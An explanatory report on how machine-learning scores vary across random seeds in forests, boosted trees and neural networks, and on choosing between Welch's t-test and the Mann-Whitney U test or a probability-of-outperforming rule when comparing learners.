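# Significance testing over random seeds: choosing Welch's t-test or the Mann-Whitney U test

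## Runs, seeds and what a significance test does

Significance testing over random seeds compares two machine-learning methods whose results depend partly on chance, such as random forests, boosted trees or neural networks. A researcher trains each method several times, changing only the seed (the number that starts the random number generator), and then applies a statistical test to the two sets of results. The test measures how surprising the gap between them would be if the methods did not really differ.

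A *learner* is a training procedure whose algorithm, settings and data are fixed, so only the random numbers vary. A *run* is one complete training and evaluation of a learner, and its *score* is the resulting measure of performance, such as accuracy or mean squared error.

### What a seed fixes

A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula. The generator starts from a number called the *seed* and computes a long series that looks random. The same seed gives the same series again. Training takes numbers from this series whenever it needs a random choice. In a random forest, they determine which rows and features go into each tree. Boosted trees use them if the user has turned on row or column sampling. In a neural network, they set the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

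scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, a documentation page for a popular Python library, has a small demonstration. It fits a linear classifier twice to the same data with the same settings, letting the generator run on between the two fits. The first coefficient of the model comes out as 8.85 the first time and 6.71 the second. Had the user passed a whole number as the seed, the generator would have gone back to its starting state before each fit and the two models would have been identical.

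Runs with the same seed can still give different results. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, a seed produces the same series of random numbers only in the same software environment, and results can differ between processor types or PyTorch releases. Some operations on graphics processors give different results from one run to the next, even on the same machine. These differences are tiny at first, but training can magnify them. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to substantial differences in performance.

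A run is nearly deterministic once its seed is fixed. The randomness comes from the choice of seed, since nobody has a reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) treats training as a function of the data and a seed, with the seed drawn uniformly from the positive integers the machine can represent. The score is therefore random too, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, model a learner's performance as a random variable. One run is one realisation of that variable, and several runs make a sample. The experimenter sees only a few scores from the distribution that all possible seeds would give. The spread of that distribution is the *seed variation*.

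Colas and colleagues add in a footnote that the seed is not a hyperparameter (a setting that one may tune). One practical reason, given on the scikit-learn page, is that a good score under one fixed seed may be luck, and the same learner may score worse when trained on new data.

### Why one run of each learner cannot settle a comparison

Suppose that A and B are each run once, and A scores 84.3 and B scores 85.2. Concluding that B is better means assuming that a second run of A would also score close to 84.3. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, reports that its researchers relied on this assumption for some time before any of them tested it. It compares the remedy to calibrating an instrument, where one measures the same object twice to find out how precise the ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length.

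Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, ran that check with one neural network for labelling words in text. They trained it 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They randomly split the trained models into two equal groups, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They compared the models in pairs, one from each group, with a standard significance test on the test data. A sound procedure should find a significant difference in at most 5 per cent of the pairs, but this one found significant differences in 11 to 34 per cent, depending on the task. On the worst task, detecting events in text, the largest gap between two models was 9 points of F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100.

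The test properly estimated whether one trained model would beat another on more data of the same kind, and often one would. But this did not justify a conclusion about the training procedure that had produced the two models, because another seed could reverse their order. Reimers and Gurevych distinguish a *model*, which is one particular set of weights, from a *learning approach*, or learner in this report's vocabulary. A larger test set makes a comparison of two models more certain, but not a comparison of two learners.

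Comparing only the best runs does not solve the problem either. Reimers and Gurevych also trained two identical learners 50 times each, chose the run of each that scored best on separate development data, and compared those two runs. They still differed significantly in 9 to 29 per cent of cases. Published rankings have the same problem. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017), changing only the seed moved the F1 scores of two then-recent name-recognition systems by about one point, enough to make either look state of the art or mediocre. Their published scores were 90.94 and 91.21, but Coakley and Gundersen recount that the system with the lower published score did better once both had many runs.

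So each learner needs several runs. By Coakley and Gundersen's account most studies make do with three to ten.

### Two learners with eight runs each

Collected runs still need analysis, as this invented example shows. Learner A is a boosted-tree model, learner B is a neural network, and the scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Learner | Scores of the eight runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
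| A (boosted trees) | 84.1, 84.2, 84.3, 84.4, 84.5, 84.6, 84.7, 84.8 | 84.45 | 0.24 |
| B (neural network) | 85.0, 85.1, 85.2, 85.3, 85.4, 85.5, 85.6, 78.5 | 84.45 | 2.41 |

B's 78.5 comes from a *failed run*, one whose training collapses or diverges so that its score lies far from the others. The *mean*, the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs, is exactly 84.45 for both learners. But B's other seven runs all beat every run of A. The lowest of them scored 85.0, and A's best run scored 84.8.

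The *standard deviation* describes how far scores typically lie from their mean. B's is ten times A's, almost entirely because of the failed run. Without that run, B would have a mean of 85.3 and a standard deviation of 0.22, slightly smaller than A's. But if some seeds make the network collapse, the run belongs in the data, because occasional collapses are part of how the learner behaves.

The *standard error* of the mean describes how far the mean would typically move if one repeated the eight-run experiment with new seeds. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar in 36 people, where individual values had a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL and their mean had a standard error of 5 mg/dL. More observations shrink the standard error (four times as many halve it) but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged. Habibzadeh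 complains that many authors report the standard error because it makes their data look less variable, so readers need to know which of the two a "±" in a results table refers to. In the eight-run example, the standard errors are about 0.09 for A and 0.85 for B.

B's large standard error reflects how little eight runs reveal about how often it fails. One failure in eight is compatible with a failure rate of one seed in fifty or one in three. If every failure lowered the score about as much as this one did, B's mean over all seeds would be near 85.2 in the first case, above A's, and near 83.0 in the second, well below A's. The two learners tie at 84.45 over these sixteen runs, but their means over all seeds may differ.

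### Null hypothesis, p-value, power

A significance test uses the observed runs to draw inferences about the distributions they came from. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no difference of a specified kind, for instance that the two learners have the same mean over all seeds. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that the definition also require every other assumption behind the calculation to be true. This matters with seeds because a researcher who trains under twenty seeds and reports the best eight can get a very small p-value from two identical learners.

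People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and related mistakes in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology.

By convention, a result is *significant* when its p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05. The *false positive rate* is how often a test reports a difference when its null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, this rate matches the threshold, so about one in twenty comparisons between identical algorithms will come out significant. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which algorithms learn by trial and error. It compares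 two sets of runs on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. Both sets use the same implementation of the same algorithm, yet the p-value is 0.031, which is a false positive at the 0.05 threshold.

The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. *Power* is how often a test detects a difference of a given size. It increases with the number of runs and the size of the difference, and decreases with a stricter significance threshold. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power. Lakens (2013) points out in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that accepting 20 per cent misses alongside 5 per cent false positives treats a false positive as four times as serious as a miss.

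Power depends on the size of a difference relative to the noise. The *standardised effect size* expresses this as the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation of the scores. A gain of half a point is large if scores vary by 0.2 from run to run, but hard to detect if they vary by 2. In the eight-run example, the standardised effect size is zero, but without the failed run it would be between three and four, which is very large.

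When a test has low power, a non-significant result is easy to mistake for evidence that two algorithms perform equally. In a second comparison, Colas and colleagues tested two versions of an algorithm that did differ, and got a p-value of 0.1 from five seeds each. They calculated that a test with five seeds per version would miss a difference as large as the observed one 51 per cent of the time, and a test with ten seeds 19 per cent of the time. With ten seeds, the p-value was 0.0037.

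Showing that two learners perform equally well requires a different kind of test, with a margin of indifference chosen beforehand, and usually more runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) calculated that an earlier comparison with two runs per method had about a 3 per cent chance of establishing equality within the chosen margin. Even if the methods were exactly equal, it would have needed twelve runs per method to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

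### Paired and unpaired runs, and the two tests

Two samples are *paired* when each score in one is matched with a score in the other, and *unpaired* otherwise. Pairing helps if matched scores tend to be high or low together, because the test can then use the differences within pairs, which vary less than the scores themselves. Some researchers pair runs by seed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this to compare training conditions for language models, and *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) bases its protocol on per-seed differences from about three seeds.

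Whether a shared seed links two learners' scores depends on what the seed controls. If it also determines how the data are split into training and test sets, both learners face the same easy or hard split, and their scores should be correlated. If it only starts the random number generator, the same number picks a column for a boosted tree and sets an initial weight in a neural network, so there is little reason to expect a seed that helps one to help the other. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired. The eight runs of A and the eight of B are also unpaired, so the order of the scores in the table has no meaning.

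*Case for omitting tied observations in the two-sample t-test* lists the two-sample t-test and the Mann-Whitney test as the two most popular choices for unpaired samples. *Welch's t-test*, the version of the t-test that does not assume equal variances, compares the two learners' mean scores. The *Mann-Whitney U test*, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ranks all the runs by score and compares how often a run of one learner beats a run of the other with how often it loses. In the eight-run example, the means are equal but the ranking strongly favours B.

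## How much scores vary across seeds in forests, boosted trees and neural networks

In the invented eight-run example, the standard deviation of the neural network's scores was ten times that of the boosted-tree model's. In real experiments, the difference between model families is sometimes much larger and sometimes much smaller, partly because the seed controls different things in each family.

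### What the seed controls in each family

A random forest trains many decision trees separately and averages their predictions. For each tree, the algorithm draws training rows with replacement (a bootstrap sample), so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It also restricts the tree's splits to randomly selected columns. A single seed determines both the row and column selections.

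Boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and this procedure needs no random numbers. Without row and column subsampling, it gives the same result under every seed, so eight runs contain no more information than one. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) left this version of boosting out of their comparison in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* because its results don't vary with the seed.

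In a neural network, the seed affects the initial weights and the order of the training examples, which most training programs reshuffle before each epoch (one pass through the data). It also affects dropout, which many networks use to switch off randomly chosen units during training, and augmentation, which image models usually use to crop or flip pictures at random. If training stops early based on a randomly chosen validation set, the seed affects the stopping point too.

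Some learners hardly use the seed. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) treat logistic regression and support vector machines as deterministic once the training data are fixed, and the scores of both had a standard deviation of 0.000 over 100 seeds.

### Why a forest's seed variation shrinks as it grows

With the training data fixed, the trees in a forest differ only in their random draws, which the algorithm makes independently for each tree. If a single tree's prediction at a point x has variance σ²(x) over seeds, then the forest's prediction there has variance σ²(x)/T, because it averages T independent trees.

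Many textbooks give a less favourable formula, which applies when the trees' predictions have a positive correlation ρ. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives the formulas for both correlated and uncorrelated trees. With correlation, the variance of the trees' average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T, and adding trees shrinks only the second term. The correlation arises when the training data vary as well as the seed, because all the trees in a forest share the quirks of one dataset. A comparison over seeds keeps the dataset fixed, so the correlation is zero and the seed variance approaches zero as trees are added.

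The same rate holds for the forest's score. Let m(x) be the prediction of an infinitely large forest and e(x) the amount by which a forest of T trees misses it. For a test case with true value y, the squared error is

(y − m − e)² = (y − m)² − 2(y − m)e + e².

The first term is the same for every seed. The second averages zero over seeds, and its variance falls as 1/T, where T is the number of trees. The third averages σ²(x)/T, and its variance falls faster than 1/T. Small forests therefore have slightly higher error on average, as well as more variation across seeds. In a large forest, the variance of the mean squared error across seeds falls as 1/T, so the standard deviation falls as 1/√T. If 100 trees give a standard deviation of 0.004, 400 trees give about 0.002 and 10,000 trees about 0.0004.

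*Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* (2013) illustrates this kind of convergence with 1,000 forests trained on one fixed dataset, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Convergence of Randomized Ensembles* (2019) treats the regression case. The remaining variation is called *algorithmic variance*, the variance of a forest's error due only to the training algorithm. *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (Lopes, 2019) shows how to estimate it for classifiers by resampling, so a user can check whether a forest is large enough without training many forests.

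A forest's seed variation depends largely on how many trees the user is willing to train. Adding trees to a boosted model is not guaranteed to reduce its seed variation, because each tree depends on the ones before it, so the variance can't simply be divided by T, the number of trees. A single neural network has no separate members whose predictions could be averaged to reduce the variation.

### Averaging scores and averaging predictions

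*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* measures a model's stability by the variance of its predictions across seeds at each test point. To reduce this variance, it proposes bagging, which trains many copies of a model, such as a neural network, and averages their predictions.

Averaging the predictions of several runs differs from averaging their scores. Suppose the true value is 10, one run predicts 8 and another predicts 12. Each has a squared error of 4, so their average score is 4. Their average prediction is 10, which has an error of 0. For squared error, the gap between these two figures always equals the variance of the runs' predictions around their average (here 4), averaged over the test cases. The ensemble's squared error can therefore never exceed the average squared error of its members.

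*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports results over five seeds for a neural network that predicts insurance claims. The mean test deviance (an error measure, so lower is better) was 0.28939, with a standard deviation of 0.00021. An ensemble of the same five runs scored 0.28903. That gain is about 1.7 times the seed standard deviation, and would be enough to make an ensemble of one method look better than single runs of an equally good method. Transformers gained more from ensembling and also varied more from seed to seed.

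An average of scores describes what a user gets from one typical run, whereas an ensemble is a different learner that takes more computation to train and yields only one score. Testing an ensemble of five networks over seeds requires several ensembles, each with its own five seeds, so eight scores take forty training runs.

### How large the variation is

Raste and colleagues compared the families on four tabular datasets: bike rentals, California house prices, telescope signals and a million home mortgages. For each combination of learner and dataset, they tuned the settings with a search of 500 trials. They then fixed those settings and the split into training and test data, and trained the learner under 50 seeds. The table below shows the gap between the best and worst of the 50 test scores as a percentage of their median.

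| Dataset (score) | Random forest | Gradient boosting | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing (mean squared error) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| California Housing (mean squared error) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Gamma Telescope (AUC) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Home Mortgage (AUC) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

XGBoost is a popular implementation of boosted trees. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. AUC was above 0.84 for all these learners, so even a substantial change in it is small as a percentage, and the figures are comparable only within a row.

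The network varied most on all four datasets. The forest varied least on all of them except Bike Sharing, where XGBoost had a slightly smaller range. But a range depends on only the highest and lowest of the 50 scores. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, was smallest for the forest on every dataset. On California Housing it was 0.0030 for XGBoost, compared with 0.0017 for the forest and 0.0050 for the network, so a few unusual runs probably account for much of XGBoost's 6.6 per cent range.

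Whether this variation matters depends on the gap between the learners. On California Housing, the network's median error was 0.232 and the forest's was 0.262. That gap is larger than the two ranges combined, so every run of the network beat every run of the forest, and one run of each would have been enough to rank them correctly. Gradient boosting and XGBoost had medians of 0.197 and 0.200, and a single run of each could easily have put either one ahead. All these figures come from one split of each dataset, and changing the split moved the scores considerably more than changing the seed did.

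Removing a source of randomness may leave the spread of scores across seeds unchanged or even widen it. Raste and colleagues also trained a network without dropout or shuffling, so that only the initial weights depended on the seed. It usually varied more than the full network. On California Housing, its range was 18.5 per cent of the median, compared with 8.0 per cent for the full network. They suggest that dropout and shuffling help training reach a good solution more reliably. Coakley and Gundersen cite related findings that different sources of randomness in deep networks have similar effects, which do not simply add up.

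Yuan and Zobel found far larger differences on text. They ran 100 seeds for each of nine models, though not every model suited all three of their tasks. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for classifying the sentiment of financial news:

| Model | Mean F1 | Standard deviation over 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.111 |
| RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.179 |
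| XLNet | 0.67 | 0.209 |

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are neural networks called transformers. They had already been trained on large amounts of text before Yuan and Zobel trained them further on this task. BERT's standard deviation was more than 100 times the forest's, whereas in the Raste study the networks' ranges were only two to nine times the forests' ranges.

Tuning may explain part of that contrast. Yuan and Zobel trained these three transformers with the same learning rate and did not tune each model separately, and a rate that suits one model may make another fail under some seeds. They reply that the lack of tuning is a fair objection only if researchers may choose a seed after seeing the results, but this does not apply to the learning rate, which researchers can legitimately tune on validation data.

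There are signs of such failures in the fake-news task. When one RoBERTa model was scored on resampled test data, its recall was 0.50 with no variation, and its precision was half its accuracy. A two-class model produces this pattern if it has collapsed to giving every statement the same label and the scores are averaged over the two classes. Large standard deviations in F1 may therefore reflect a mixture of working and collapsed models more than a smooth spread of quality.

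Some transformers are much more stable across seeds than others. On yes-or-no questions, T5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.020, while four other transformers trained on the same task had standard deviations between 0.083 and 0.210.

Larger models do not always vary less across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from three seeds for each of several ways of training code-writing language models. The standard deviation was about half a percentage point or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

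A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. That study calculates a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 around its standard deviation of 4.4. For an observed standard deviation of 0.5, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.3 to 3.1. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed, and there is some reason to doubt this because one run scored 8 points below two nearly identical ones.

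The spread also depends on which score is used. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Le and Cao then measured certified robustness, the percentage of test images for which a program could prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. For one size of change, this had a mean of 54.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because they stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of 50 networks on ImageNet, a large image collection, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the best and worst seeds were 0.5 points apart.

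### Two cases where the seed matters for boosted trees

Scores from tree-based learners can vary enough across seeds that a few seeds are not enough. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, used two boosted-tree libraries, LightGBM and XGBoost, to forecast the total monthly value of transactions on an online marketplace. Over eight seeds, the average percentage error ranged from 15.7 to 49.8 with LightGBM and from 11.1 to 18.3 with XGBoost.

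The task was unusually hard for trees. A tree cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, and the marketplace total is far above the figure for any single buyer. Islam and Mohammed therefore added the total to the training data as one heavily weighted extra series. The forecasts were also recursive, meaning the model's prediction for one month became an input for the next, so small differences between seeds grew. In a separate comparison with five seeds, the standard deviation of LightGBM's error was 0.3 points when each forecast used real past values and 10.6 points when the same model ran recursively.

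The third library, CatBoost, ran without the extra weighting. It had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over eight seeds but an average error of 91.9 per cent, so a model can vary little across seeds and still be poor.

In more ordinary tasks the seed can still decide a close comparison. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (Dong, Wang and Tewari, 2026) used XGBoost to predict how similar people find two mixtures of smells. It tried two sets of input features. The first described each pair of mixtures as a whole, and the second added 16 features about individual molecules. Each tree was trained on a random 80 per cent of the rows and columns, so the scores depended on the seed. The scores below are correlations with human ratings, averaged over the same five data splits for every seed.

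| Seed | First feature set | With added features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7862 | 0.7858 |
| 1 | 0.7866 | 0.7893 |
| 2 | 0.7876 | 0.7877 |
| 3 | 0.7885 | 0.7878 |
| 4 | 0.7896 | 0.7888 |

The version with the added features has a mean 0.0002 higher but does better under only two of the five seeds. A study using only seed 1 would have reported an improvement, and one using only seed 4 a loss. The difference in means is about an eighth of the standard deviation across seeds. Dong and colleagues conclude that the added features bring no consistent benefit.

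The count of two wins out of five also depends on matching runs by seed number, which may mean little when the two versions have different features to sample from. Comparing every score in the first column with every score in the second gives the version with added features 14 wins out of 25.

### The shape of the scores

A standard deviation describes a set of scores well if they follow a *normal distribution*, the symmetric bell curve in which about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Checking whether they do requires far more runs than most studies make.

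Coakley and Gundersen trained image classifiers and time-series forecasters with 100 seeds per setting. They kept the data, the split and the software fixed and set every operation to run deterministically. The study took 18,600 runs. The classifiers were ResNets (convolutional networks) and vision transformers. The forecasters ranged from a simple linear model to transformers with more than ten million parameters.

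They applied the Shapiro-Wilk test to 122 of the resulting distributions. This test sorts the scores and measures how closely they follow the values expected from a sorted normal sample of the same size. Its statistic, W, is near 1 when the match is good. Of the 122 distributions, 71 failed at the 0.05 level (12 of 28 in image classification and 59 of 94 in forecasting).

With 100 runs, the test can detect departures from normality that are too small to matter, so Coakley and Gundersen also looked at the size of W. They treat scores as approximately normal if W is at least 0.98 and as substantially non-normal if it is below 0.95. W was below 0.98 in all 71 cases, with a mild departure in 32 and a substantial one in 39. Forecasting accounted for 37 of the substantial departures, and ResNet56, a 56-layer classifier, accounted for the other two.

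Their results suggest that image classifier accuracies often depart from normality, but usually not by much. They concluded that there was no systematic departure after testing whether more than half of the distributions failed a normality test. But if all 28 distributions had been normal, a test at the 0.05 level would have rejected only one or two of them, and it rejected 12. The departures are usually small partly because the accuracy of a fully trained classifier averages many nearly independent right and wrong answers.

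The forecasting results look quite different. These are the four forecasters' mean absolute errors (lower is better) when predicting 336 hours ahead on one dataset of electricity-transformer temperatures.

| Forecaster | Mean error | Standard deviation | Skewness | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer (transformer) | 0.4756 | 0.0091 | 1.38 | 0.910 |
| iTransformer (transformer) | 0.4328 | 0.0012 | 0.23 | 0.992 |
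| TSMixer (multilayer perceptron) | 0.4299 | 0.0022 | 1.93 | 0.818 |
| NLinear (linear) | 0.4277 | 0.0062 | 8.36 | 0.259 |

*Skewness* measures asymmetry. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the long tail is on the side of high values. For an error score, positive skewness means a few runs are much worse than the rest. For accuracy, such runs are in the lower tail and make the skewness negative.

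NLinear has the best mean of the four, and its scores are by far the least normally distributed. Its best and worst runs differ by 0.0608. If 99 runs had scored the same and one had been worse by that amount, the standard deviation would be 0.0061, almost exactly the 0.0062 that Coakley and Gundersen report. Nearly all of NLinear's spread on this dataset could therefore come from a single run, and the other 99 may be closer together than the runs of any of the other three models.

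Early stopping may produce some of these stragglers. In another of their experiments, on a similar dataset, the errors from 100 NLinear runs had a range of 0.0269 when training could stop early. When every run trained for the full ten epochs, the range fell to 0.0008 and the mean error also fell. Training had probably stopped too soon under some seeds. Longer training does not always narrow the range, though. ResNet20's range fell from 11.0 percentage points after ten epochs to 1.2 after 200, but Autoformer's roughly tripled between its first and tenth epochs, and its mean error rose.

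In forecasting, unusually bad runs were more common than unusually good ones. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if its score lay more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the scores. In a normal distribution, about 0.35% of runs fall that far out on each side. Among forecasting models, 0.36% of runs were unusually good and 2.83% were unusually bad. For image classifiers trained from random weights, the figures were 0.86% and 1.0%. It makes sense for bad outliers to be more common when most runs already come close to the best result the learner can reach, because a run can then be much worse than the typical run but only slightly better.

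### Failed runs and two peaks

If enough training runs fail, their scores form a second peak in the distribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs of a language model that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, ended between 19.0 and 19.7 in five runs and at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 in the other three.

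*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer screen, found that about 40 per cent of runs on the hardest task scored near 0.09 and about 60 per cent near 0.80. Those figures imply a mean of about 0.52, which hardly any single run would score. The evidence for two peaks is suggestive at best, since it comes from ten seeds and a test for a second peak gave a p-value of 0.07. The study also repeated its training with three draws of training data and eight seeds, and found that a given seed had little consistent effect across draws, so there were no good seeds to carry over to new data.

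*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes a similar split between working and collapsed runs when a small language model learns from a larger one. It uses three to six seeds per setting, which is too few to estimate how often runs collapse.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) treats such scores as a mixture of successful and failing runs. If a fraction q of runs fail and score on average D points below the successful ones, the overall mean is qD below the mean of the successful runs. The overall variance is the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by their shares of the runs, plus q(1 − q)D².

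In the eight-run example, the failed run scored 6.8 points below the average of the network's other runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.22. If one seed in twenty failed like that, the mean would fall by only 0.34 points, but the standard deviation would rise to about 1.5. Nearly all of that spread would come from the failures, so the standard deviation would be a poor measure of how closely the successful runs agree.

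A small sample can easily miss failed runs. If one run in twenty fails on average, a sample of three runs contains no failures 86 per cent of the time, and a sample of eight contains none 66 per cent of the time. The experimenter then sees a few scores close together and has no reason to suspect a second peak.

Mixtures can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that the most common score can jump abruptly as a model grows, while the mean rises gradually. This happens because the proportion of successful runs changes with size, and once it passes a certain point, success becomes the most common result. A study with one or a few seeds per size will therefore tend to show a sudden leap.

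### What to expect when comparing families

Two learners from different families therefore usually have unequal spreads. The standard deviations of a large forest and a fine-tuned transformer may differ by a factor of 100. Two neural networks can differ nearly as much. On road-traffic data, Coakley and Gundersen measured a standard deviation of 0.0232 for Autoformer and 0.0004 for iTransformer, a ratio of 58. Spreads can differ even within one architecture. On the same images, ResNet56 had a standard deviation of 0.61 points and ResNet110 had one of 0.17.

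These ratios are hard to predict. In image classification, neither a model's size nor its mean accuracy reliably predicted its spread across seeds. In forecasting, smaller models had the lower standard deviation in 111 of 138 comparisons, but much of that pattern came from Autoformer and NLinear, the largest and smallest models.

Unequal shapes are just as common as unequal variances. On the transformer-temperature data, iTransformer's errors were close to normal and NLinear's were far from normal, although both learners used the same data and the same 100 seeds. Some tests assume that the two distributions have equal variances, or that they have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Comparisons between learners often violate these assumptions.

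When two learners' score distributions have different shapes, it can also be unclear which learner is better. Suppose one learner scores 0.60 under every seed, while another scores 0.80 in 60 per cent of runs and 0.09 in the rest. The first has the higher mean, 0.60 against about 0.52, but loses 60 per cent of comparisons between single runs.

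## Better on average or more likely to win: two meanings of "A beats B"

"Learner A beats learner B" can mean that A has the higher average score over all seeds, or that a random run of A will probably score higher than a random run of B. Usually both are true or neither is, but failed runs and skewed scores can make only one of them true. A researcher then has to decide which meaning matters before choosing a test.

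### The two quantities

Let X_A and X_B be the scores of one random run of each learner, with independently drawn seeds and higher scores being better. The *difference in expected score* is

Δ = E[X_A] − E[X_B],

where E stands for the average over all seeds. Δ has the same units as the score and is zero when the two means are equal. *When +1% Is Not Enough* takes this expected improvement as its quantity of interest.

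The *probability of outperforming* is

P(A>B) = Pr(X_A > X_B) + ½ Pr(X_A = X_B).

If the probability that a run of A beats a run of B is 0.5, neither learner has the advantage. We can estimate this probability from unpaired runs by comparing every run of A with every run of B and calculating the fraction that A wins, counting each tie as half a win. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) uses the same definition, but counts a tie as a full win when the aim is only to match or exceed another method.

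If both learners' scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the two quantities are linked by

P(A>B) = Φ(Δ / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Both then favour the same learner. With equal standard deviations, a lead of half a standard deviation gives a P(A>B) of 0.64, a lead of one gives 0.76 and a lead of two gives 0.92.

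P(A>B) depends on the variation over seeds as well as the difference in means. Suppose one random forest's mean squared error is on average 0.001 lower than another's, and both have a standard deviation of 0.004 over seeds with 100 trees. The better forest then wins 57 per cent of comparisons. With 10,000 trees each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0004, and the better forest wins 96 per cent of comparisons if the gap in average error stays at 0.001.

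### Two definitions of a superior learner

Reimers and Gurevych define a superior approach in both ways. In the first definition, A is superior if its expected test score is higher, which they match to Welch's t-test. In the second, A is superior if P(A ≥ B) is above 0.5, and they recommend the Mann-Whitney test for unpaired runs and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired ones. The signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, so it only loosely fits a definition based purely on wins. Both definitions average over new datasets as well as seeds, though they admit that researchers can rarely draw new datasets.

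The "≥" in their formula counts a tie as a win for both learners, which is a problem when scores tie, as accuracies on a small test set often do. If each learner wins 40 per cent of comparisons and the rest are ties, P(A ≥ B) and P(B ≥ A) are both 0.6, so by this formula each learner is superior to the other. Counting each tie as half a win gives both learners 0.5.

They also checked both approaches on identical learners, using 25 runs on each side. Across seven text-labelling tasks, Welch's test found a significant difference in 4.6 to 5.2 per cent of comparisons and the signed-rank test in 4.7 to 5.0 per cent, close to the intended 5 per cent. But identical learners have equal means and a P(A>B) of 0.5, so both null hypotheses were true, and the experiment could not show how the tests behave when only one is true.

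### Requiring A to win three times out of four

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, base a decision rule on P(A>B). With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so they also set a threshold for P(A>B) to check that an improvement is large enough to matter. They recommend 0.75, which separated random fluctuations well from published improvements on the five deep-learning tasks they studied.

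They advise pairing the runs so that both learners in a pair use the same data split and, as far as possible, the same seeds. The researcher calculates the share of pairs that A wins, then resamples the pairs with replacement many times to get a 95 per cent confidence interval for that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

Only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75, so A can pass with a share below 0.75. If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, its share is 0.69 and the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, so A passes. The rule rejects improvements that are clearly below the threshold, but it doesn't establish that an improvement is above it.

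The recommended number of runs is 29 per learner. It comes from a sample-size formula for the Mann-Whitney test,

n ≥ ((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)))²,

where γ is the value of P(A>B) to detect and each 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent error rate, one for false positives and one for misses. With γ = 0.75 the right-hand side is 28.9. With γ = 0.6 it is about 180, and with γ = 0.55 more than 700.

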